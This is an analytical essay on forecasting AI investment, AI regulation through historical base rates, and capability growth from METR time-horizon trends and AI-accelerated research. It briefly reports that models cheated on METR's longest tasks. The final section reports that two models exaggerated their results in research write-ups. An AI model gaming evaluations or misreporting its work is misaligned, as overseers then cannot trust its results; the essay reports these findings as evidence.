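Share prices can still affect investment. Companies that depend on outside money will have a harder time raising it if lenders lose confidence, which matters more now than when the largest companies paid for everything in cash. PIMCO notes that shareholders have generally punished companies with a less convincing plan for earning a return on AI capex, which gives managers a reason to cut that spending. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) adds that debt and opaque financing link the large technology companies with their suppliers and private lenders, so trouble at one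 can spread to the others.

Lower share prices also reduce consumer spending. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses the standard estimate that people spend about two cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, a loss of $10 trillion would reduce spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. The economy could therefore slow while AI investment continued, so a slowdown would not prove that the AI boom had ended.

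Companies cutting their published spending plans, cancelling chip orders or abandoning leases would be better evidence that the boom is ending than a fall in share prices. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, listed early plans for 2026 of about $200 billion for Amazon, $175 billion to $185 billion for Alphabet and more than $115 billion for Meta. A forecast of 2027 capital spending should give much more weight to the companies' plans for that year than to a bad month for the Nasdaq.

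## Forecasting regulation from earlier laws and treaties

Governments already regulate AI in very different ways, so "Will AI be regulated?" is too vague a question to forecast. China opened a consultation on rules for generative AI five months after the release of ChatGPT, according to *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (Wu and Liu, 2023). Binding rules took effect in August 2023. The European Union passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and postponed its most demanding duties in 2026. In the United States, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, contained one enacted statute as of August 2026: the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which targets sexual images published without consent, including those made with AI.

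A forecaster can replace the vague question of whether AI will be regulated with four others: whether a dedicated law will pass, by what date, how much it will require, and whether it will apply on schedule. Suppose a law has a 50% chance of passing by a given date, a 40% chance of containing a particular duty if it passes, and a 50% chance of applying that duty on time if it contains it. A forecaster could then correctly say either that regulation is as likely as not or that there is a 10% chance that companies will have this duty on the planned date.

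### Six earlier technologies

The table gives US dates. A law counts only if Congress wrote it for the technology and it binds private companies in general.

| Technology | First commercial or public use | First dedicated federal law | Disaster behind the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1884 (antipyrine, an early synthetic drug) | 1906, Pure Food and Drug Act | None; journalists had exposed fraudulent remedies |
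| Aviation | 1914 (first scheduled airline) | 1926, Air Commerce Act | No single crash |
| Nuclear energy | 1945 (atomic bombs) | 1946, Atomic Energy Act | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 (insulin from modified bacteria) | None | None |
| Internet | 1989 (first public dial-up provider) | No general law | None |
| Data protection | 1951 (first US commercial computer) | No general law | None |

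Several of these dates depend on judgement. People sold remedies for centuries before 1884, and the nuclear law came 11 years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station.

Disasters did more to make existing laws stricter than to produce the first ones. The 1906 act dealt mainly with adulteration and false labels. Congress did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, after a medicine had killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 followed a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people. A 1910 law already required large passenger ships to carry a radio when the *Titanic* sank in 1912. Wu and Liu partly blame unregulated radio traffic for the sinking, and Congress introduced radio licences four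 months later.

The three technologies without a dedicated law are easy to forget because they have no memorable date. Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none. Federal guidelines bound laboratories that took federal money, and in 1986 the White House divided oversight of the products among existing agencies, which regulated them under older laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed legal system rarely needs new law for a new technology. A forecaster therefore shouldn't count a technology as unregulated just because it has no dedicated law.

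The EU and its predecessor treated the same three technologies differently, adopting directives on genetically modified organisms in 1990, data protection in 1995 and online commerce in 2000. For these technologies, a forecast depends more on which government it covers than on which technology serves as the precedent.

### Turning the dates into a hazard rate

Laws took 22 years for medicines, 12 for aviation and 1 for nuclear energy, a total of 35 years. Three cases were still open in 2026, after 44 years for recombinant DNA, 37 for the internet and 75 for data protection, which adds 156 years to the total.

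| What the forecaster counts | Laws | Years of waiting | Rate per year | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only technologies that got a law | 3 | 35 | 8.6% | 16% | 59% |
| All six, general laws only | 3 | 191 | 1.6% | 3% | 15% |
| All six, including narrower laws | 5 | 107 | 4.7% | 9% | 38% |

Leaving out the open cases makes a law within two years look five times as likely. The last row treats data protection as first regulated in 1970, when Congress regulated credit files, and the internet as first regulated in 1998, when Congress protected children's data online. Under that definition, the TAKE IT DOWN Act would already count as the first federal AI law.

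The estimate is very uncertain because there are so few cases. Even if the six technologies were a fair sample, three laws in 191 years would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.6% a year. Data protection accounts for 75 of those years, and excluding it raises the rate from 1.6% to 2.6%. Assuming a constant rate is convenient because the forecaster doesn't need to decide when AI began. The chance of a law in the next two years is the same whether AI is dated from 1956 or 2022.

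A forecaster who thinks AI resembles only the other software technologies would keep just the internet and data protection in the reference class. That class has no general laws in 112 years of waiting, but the rate is not zero. A common rule of thumb divides 3 by the years of waiting to get an upper limit with 95% confidence, which here is 2.7% a year. For a single estimate, the forecaster can count half a law instead of none, which gives 0.4% a year.

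### How often proposals become law

Once a bill exists, the forecaster can use the record of other bills.

| Proposals | Share that became law |
|---|---|
| All measures introduced in the US Congress, 2023–2024 | 1.4% |
| Bills passed by the House of Representatives, 2017–2023 | 35–40% |
| AI bills introduced in US states, 2025 | 12% |
| EU proposals signed or withdrawn, 2019–2024 | About 90% signed |

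The figure for Congress combines Rogers's (2025) count of 19,316 measures introduced in those two years, published by the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, with TribLive's count of 274 enacted, taken from the GovTrack database. Rogers counts 636 as passed, but more than a quarter of those were ceremonial, such as the designation of National Blueberry Month. The rate used to be higher. POPVOX (2011) put it at about 5% of bills since 1999, excluding resolutions. The current Congress enacted 101 laws in its first 534 days, according to Legis1, and has not been much busier than the last.

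The chance that a single bill passes differs from the chance that any bill on the same subject passes. If members introduce 30 bills on AI incident reporting, each with a 1.4% chance of passing, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 35%. But the outcomes are not independent, because the same committee chair or president can stop all 30.

The odds improve greatly as a bill advances. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed bills through three Congresses. In each one, 28% of the bills that passed the House became law on their own. Congress inserted the text of another 7% to 12% into larger packages, such as the annual defence bill. This second route is becoming more common, and a forecaster who tracks only a bill's own number will miss it. Many of the bills behind these averages were uncontroversial, so the starting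 estimate for a contested AI bill should be lower.

In the EU, only the Commission can normally propose a law, so weak ideas tend to be dropped before they become proposals and are missing from the counts. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* reports 415 laws signed and 43 proposals withdrawn between 2019 and 2024. The laws took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature, or 24 months excluding urgent measures such as those for the pandemic. But these averages cover only finished laws. A 2016 proposal on social security was still unfinished in 2024, and one on women in boardrooms had spent ten years in the Council, where the member states' governments vote. The AI Act took about 38 months even though Parliament and the Council agreed on it at first reading, which is close to the 39 months that the European Parliamentary Research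 Service (2024) gives for laws that needed a second reading.

### How much the laws require

Legislators pass narrow rules much more often than broad ones. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState, counts 1,208 AI bills introduced in US states in 2025 and 144 enacted. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts only measures likely to affect private developers and users of AI, and found 210 such bills, of which about 20 passed. The success rates are similar, but using the figure of 144 laws would greatly overstate how much states regulated companies. *The State of State AI* also found that legislators had moved from sweeping frameworks to narrower rules, mostly about transparency.

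California moved in the same direction. In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. A year later the governor signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, and its governor secured amendments that brought it closer to California's. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

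Illinois went further with a law that also begins to apply in 2027 and will require independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). But Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found no other state about to pass a comparable law. States had enacted 109 AI laws of all kinds by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Fourteen of the 109 concerned companion chatbots, a subject on which both parties were active.

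*GPS-Bench* (2026), which tests a computer model of policymaking, similarly finds that rules against harms people already feel, such as scams and deepfakes, pass more easily in the model. The model makes separate forecasts of whether a rule will pass and whether governments will implement it. It reproduced 15 of 17 real decisions from 2022 to 2025. With so few decisions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about two thirds to 97%, and reproducing known decisions is easier than forecasting new ones.

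*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a multi-round survey of a panel of experts on European AI policy, who thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict the development of ever larger models for safety reasons.

### Whether laws apply on schedule

A signed law can still arrive late. The table compares the AI Act with four other major EU laws.

| EU law | Proposed | Signed | Main duties due | What happened |
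|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | Applied on time |
| Medical devices | September 2012 | April 2017 | May 2020 | Applied a year late, with more time for many older devices |
| Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | February 2024 | Applied on time |
| Deforestation | November 2021 | May 2023 | December 2024 | Postponed twice by the end of 2025, to December 2026 |
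| AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |

Two of the four earlier laws were late, but these are well-known laws and not a random sample, so "about half" is only a starting point. The likely cause of the delays is more informative than that rate. The medical device and deforestation rules depended on certifiers, databases or paperwork that had to be ready before companies could comply. Similarly, companies covered by the high-risk part of the AI Act, which applies to uses such as hiring and medical care, were waiting for technical standards that were behind schedule. A forecaster in 2024 who had asked what else needed to be ready would have had good reason to expect a delay.

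The postponement was quick. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 and that they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. High-risk systems built into other products now have until August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The amendment that delayed these broad duties also added a narrow ban on AI tools that create sexual images of real people without consent.

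Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and thinks the EU has only gained time. If so, the EU could well delay the Act again or reduce its duties. Colorado has already done both. It passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and, as Brennen reports, cut it back substantially in 2026. California's narrower law took effect on time. Strict laws seem more likely to be delayed, so multiplying the average chance that a law is strict by the average chance that it takes effect on time will overestimate the chance of both.

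*Accountability in AI* (2021) observed that the path from general principles to an EU proposal had been about twice as fast for AI as for data protection. But the path from proposal to application will be slightly slower for AI. Under the new dates, the main high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, compared with a little over six years for the General Data Protection Regulation.

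### How long treaties take

Treaties need agreement on a text and then enough countries to ratify it.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Years from talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Nuclear Test Ban | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 5 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 5 |
| Biological Weapons | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 17 |
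| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban | 1994 | 1996 | Not in force | 32 so far |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 3 |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 1995 | 1998 | 2005 | 10 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 2011 | 2016 | 2016 | 5 |

The median is 5.5 years regardless of when, or whether, the comprehensive test ban takes effect. The hazard rate for the seven completed treaties is 7 ÷ 51, or 14% a year.

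That list leaves out talks that never produced a text. In 1995 governments agreed to negotiate an end to producing nuclear material for weapons, but the negotiations have hardly begun. Talks on inspections for biological weapons started the same year and collapsed in 2001. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but no treaty limiting them is in force. Adding these three and the comprehensive test ban raises the total wait to 132 years and lowers the rate to about 5% a year. The chance of a treaty taking effect within five years of the start of talks drops from 52% to 24%.

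The forecaster must still multiply this by the chance that talks begin, and must also forecast which countries would take part. The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States and set no emission limits for China. An AI treaty without those two countries would leave out the best-known developers. A treaty that takes effect may also change little. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, leaves each country considerable freedom over how to apply its principles to private companies.

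### Congress after the November 2026 elections

We can apply these base rates to the earlier question of whether the United States will enact a federal statute by the end of 2028 that requires AI developers to report safety incidents to a federal agency. The period almost exactly matches the term of the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans for bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm, and the cost of electricity for data centres.

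President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Congress has overridden about 7% of regular vetoes since 1789. None of the three Congresses that Volden and Wiseman studied had one party in control of both chambers and the other in the White House. A closer precedent is the Congress of 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled both chambers and George W. Bush was president. That Congress enacted 460 laws, according to Legis1, so divided control does not stop lawmaking in general, though it makes bills that the president opposes harder to pass.

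Congress could get AI rules past a presidential veto by putting them in the annual defence bill. The 2026 bill included AI provisions, among them a requirement that intelligence agencies test the models they use, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those rules apply to the government, not to developers. But the only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of a defence bill, which he had rejected partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from liability.

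State laws could also help a federal law pass. A company facing different deadlines in California and New York may prefer a single national rule. In 2003 Congress passed a spam email law that overrode most of California's stricter rules shortly before they were due to take effect. A federal AI law could likewise reduce the total amount of regulation. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports a bipartisan House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the threat of a veto because it favours light rules. Light rules are also a reasonable forecast of what a successful bill would contain.

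For a rough estimate, suppose the House has a 70% chance of passing a bill with a reporting duty. If about 10% of such bills become law inside a larger package, that route contributes 7 percentage points. The usual 28% rate for separate laws is much too high for a bill the president dislikes. A rate of 5% contributes another 3.5 points, for a total of about 10%. This is a defensible forecast, since the hazard rates gave between 3% and 16% for the same two years. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was much more probable than people expected, partly because a crisis could overcome the president's opposition.

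### Nuclear weapons, medicines or the internet

In debates over AI regulation, people tend to choose the precedent that matches how dangerous they think AI is. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) uses biotechnology and the internet, and argues that targeted early rules allowed both to flourish. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses aviation and medicines instead, and reports that flying became more than 1,000 times safer as rules grew stricter.

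*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on AI systems that companies use internally, explicitly chooses its precedents by how widely harm could spread. The main ones are rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, whose harm can spread as widely as the authors fear AI's could. In the United States, a manufacturer also needs a certificate before test-flying a new aircraft, and the builder of a test reactor needs a permit, but the report puts these examples in an appendix because a crash or a reactor accident usually does local damage.

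All three works use history to recommend rules, as do many of the studies reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which examine nuclear regulators, liability rules and accident reporting as possible models for AI. Aviation's safety record is evidence that strict rules can work, but it is little evidence of whether Congress will pass them for AI. Such recommendations are more useful for forecasting what a law will contain, since legislators who have decided to act often copy an existing model. The AI Act, for example, borrowed much of its structure from EU product safety law.

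Forecasting whether a law will pass requires past cases with similar politics, which may not be those with similar dangers. Congress was able to regulate nuclear energy within a year because the government already owned the reactors, the material and most of the knowledge. Airlines and aircraft makers wanted federal rules in 1926 to reassure passengers and investors. AI differs from both cases because private companies own the leading systems and disagree about regulation. Wu and Liu also object that nuclear inspectors have few sites to watch, with about 440 power reactors and nine nuclear-armed countries, whereas AI is in use almost everywhere. That objection is weaker for rules that cover only the few developers of the most capable models.

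A forecast should still account for AI's danger, because a disaster could make legislation more likely. Suppose the chance of a federal reporting law by the end of 2028 is 10% without a serious AI disaster and 40% with one. Someone who puts the chance of such a disaster at 5% should forecast 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10%, or 11.5%. Someone who puts it at 50% should forecast 25%. The 40% is a guess, and improving it would require a list of past disasters, including those after which legislators did nothing. But the two forecasters can now argue about the chance of a disaster and its effect on Congress instead of which earlier technology AI most resembles.

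## Forecasting capability growth from performance trends

The base rate for capability growth is a trend rather than a count of events, because new models come out every few months and the uncertainty is about how much better they will be. AI's history can supply the trend, but it is too short to show how large the errors from extrapolating it are likely to be, so evidence about those errors has to come from technologies with longer records.

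### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, a technology's cost changes by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μ × t)

The rate μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. For solar panels it was −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year.

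Wright's law links cost to production instead of time. It comes from a 1936 paper by Theodore Wright on the cost of aircraft:

cost = cost of the first unit × (total produced so far)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, every doubling of total output reduces unit cost by the same percentage. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. That makes the law a slightly awkward fit for AI, where each generation of models is a new design.

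The two laws often give the same forecast. If output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year under either law. Their forecasts differ only when output starts to grow faster or slower, as it might for AI if investment fell.

Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting later costs from various past dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best and Moore's law was "not far behind", according to their summary as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes the result as a rough tie. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement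 between them is weak evidence that either is right. For AI, Moore's law is easier to use because models' release dates are known, while it is unclear what would count as total production.

### How far past trends missed

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and chemicals to milk and beer, to find out how large the errors in Moore's law forecasts usually are. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year with enough earlier data, they extrapolated the average change over the previous five years, producing 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

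They treated progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the effect of a shock is permanent, so nothing makes up for a bad year later. Their formula for the expected squared error, also in logarithms, is

squared error ÷ K² = (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. The first τ in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ² ÷ m comes from having estimated the trend wrongly, which does little harm over one year and a great deal over 20. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K from few data. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

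| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

For solar panels, K was 0.15. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would have a typical error of 7.7 × 0.15, or about 1.16, which puts it off by a factor of about 3.2.

In the hindcasts, errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. After they applied a single correction for these shocks to all technologies, the formula matched the spread of errors well. More than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress had been slower than forecast. Forecasts based on longer records also had smaller errors, as expected if the underlying rates are stable.

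These results somewhat overstate how well trend forecasting works. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which ones had improved, and a forecaster at the time would not have had that record. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13% a year. A trend can also end after decades of improvement, as it did when chip speeds stopped rising in about 2004.

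### How often progress jumped

Some technologies have improved in sudden jumps, which a random walk with ordinary shocks makes very unlikely, so it is useful to count past jumps. The research group AI Impacts searched history for these discontinuities and measured each by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrived at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* classifies a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 of those had a large one.

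That suggests a base rate of about 50%, or 40% for large jumps, but the researchers searched for cases of potentially discontinuous progress, so the chance for an ordinary technology is lower. They also identified robust discontinuities, which clearly diverged from the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes 37 trends and counts ten events that were both large and robust. The best-known example is the atomic bomb, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. These figures are shares of trends with no fixed time period, so a forecaster would need to add up the years each trend covers to turn them into a hazard rate.

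Measuring discontinuities in years of progress creates a further difficulty for AI. AI Impacts would count a jump as a moderate discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of progress, which is a more than 100,000-fold increase for a measure that doubles every seven months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a jump that many people found startling. That jump put AI about six months ahead of its trend, a twentieth of the ten-year threshold. The historical counts are therefore relevant to the chance of an enormous leap, but they are of little use for predicting whether AI will progress twice as fast next year.

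### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely used trend in AI capability is the growth of METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled programmers to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

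METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours or succeeds at half of all two-hour jobs. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to a freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the project.

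*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of METR's tasks were too long for the model to complete. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

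Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) had already lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% when it corrected a statistical mistake. Cheating affects the longest tasks most. Reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

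The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the range where difficulty barely rises partly reflects the choice of tasks.

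### Seven months or four

METR originally estimated, from models released since 2019, that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Using only models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time produces about 11-fold growth (2^(24 ÷ 7)), while a four-month doubling time produces 64-fold growth (2⁶). Two forecasters who fit exponential trends to the same chart can therefore differ by a factor of about six because one started the trend line later.

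Farmer and Lafond's results support using the longer record unless there is a reason to think the process has changed. In January 2026 Cotra relied mainly on that record and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half that. One model with a very wide confidence interval does not prove that the shorter window is right, but the shorter window is also plausible because AI companies began using far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This method works best where a computer can check the answer.

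Other technologies offer a guide to how surprising a switch in doubling time from seven months to four should be. DNA sequencing, the fastest improver in Farmer and Lafond's sample, had a K of 0.83. If AI's time horizon were equally erratic, a two-year forecast from six yearly changes would have a typical error of about 1.75 (2.1 × 0.83), or a factor of nearly six. A forecast of 11-fold growth would then range from about 2-fold to about 60-fold. The sample tracks costs rather than time horizons, and AI's trend may be steadier than that of sequencing. Even so, anyone who published the 11-fold forecast with a narrow range was ignoring the record of other fast-improving technologies.

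For the earlier question about METR's highest estimate for any model released by the end of 2027, the starting level matters even more. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the seven-month trend reaches about 120 hours and the four-month trend about 650. That is a factor of 5.5, smaller than the factor of 12 between the ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The forecaster should start from METR's newest estimates where possible and say which set of tasks will be used to settle the question.

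### Cost curves, AI winters or the recent trend

People who disagree about capability growth can each choose a reference class that supports their forecast. Those who expect a slowdown can cite the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funders lost patience with researchers who had promised too much. Those who expect steady progress can cite the cost curves of other technologies. Those who expect rapid progress can answer that nothing else has improved this fast, so only the recent AI trend counts.

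Two AI winters in the 70 years since the field began give a hazard rate of about 3% a year, or a 13% chance of another within five years. But the winters were collapses of funding and confidence, and measured performance did not necessarily stall. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a chart in a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards. Russell and Norvig extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. The ratings cover both winters. Chess is only one narrow skill, and faster computers account for much of the improvement, but the example suggests that the winters are a better precedent for investment than for a well-defined measure of capability.

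Cost curves for the 53 technologies can inform AI forecasts by showing how reliably a rate of improvement persisted and how the forecast errors grew. The rates themselves should not be applied to AI, because most of the technologies improved by 10% a year or less and AI's measured rate is much higher. This approach applies Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion of comparing a different quantity to trends.

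A recent trend gives a rate of growth but little information about when that rate will change. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of the chance of a change. If a trend has held for n years without a break, the chance that it holds for k more is (n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1). For a trend that has held for six years, the chance of lasting two more is 7 ÷ 9, which leaves a 22% chance of a break in either direction. Even a forecaster who dismisses every outside precedent should still allow for that chance of a break.

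The most useful approach combines AI's own rate of improvement with the forecast errors observed for other technologies. This assumes that the shocks that affect AI progress are similar to those that affect the other technologies. The strongest reason to doubt this is that AI now does some of the research that improves AI.

### When AI speeds up its own development

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

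The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the higher figures.

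A smaller METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), points the same way. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared the two models with each other, so it does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

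One year of doubled progress would not be extraordinary for a fast-improving technology, so the doubling alone does not show that past trends no longer apply. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks. The standard deviation of those shocks, K, rose by about 0.76 for each 1.0 of yearly improvement. A year with twice the average progress is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations above average, which should happen about one year in ten. The frequency ranges from about one year in six for DNA sequencing to one in 50 for transistors.

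The forecast depends on whether the acceleration will last. In a random walk, a good year leaves the technology permanently ahead but does not raise the progress expected in the next year. If AI is doing the research, a better model speeds up the development of its successor, so the rate of progress can keep rising. Acceleration is not entirely new. Farmer and Lafond cite studies which found that computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may hold only for 50 years or less. Those changes took decades, though, and none of the 53 technologies in the sample could take over most of its own development.

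Two writers interpret the same Anthropic chart differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when Mythos arrived, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks there was both a jump and a lasting increase in speed, and finds that a line 1.63 times as steep fits well after the jump. Only the lasting increase should affect next year's growth rate, so dprkay's reading implies a more moderate forecast than METR's headline figure.

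The difference becomes very large when the trends are extrapolated. The table is based on the assumptions that the four-month doubling time applies to the period before the speed-up, and that the doubling time shortens in proportion as the index rises faster.

| Assumption | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | 3-fold | 11-fold |
| Four-month doubling | 8-fold | 64-fold |
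| Four-month doubling, 1.3 times as fast | 15-fold | 220-fold |
| Four-month doubling, twice as fast | 64-fold | 4,100-fold |
| Four-month doubling, three times as fast | 512-fold | 260,000-fold |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore allows two-year forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. At the top of the range, a 12-hour horizon would become one of about 1,500 working years. No one could collect human completion times for tasks that long, so the extrapolated figure would not mean much.

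In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. They now expect that by some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development, a company would do better to rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. METR's report was the biggest single reason they changed their forecast, so the forecast and METR's finding should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

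### What models could not yet do in research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested a harder part of research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

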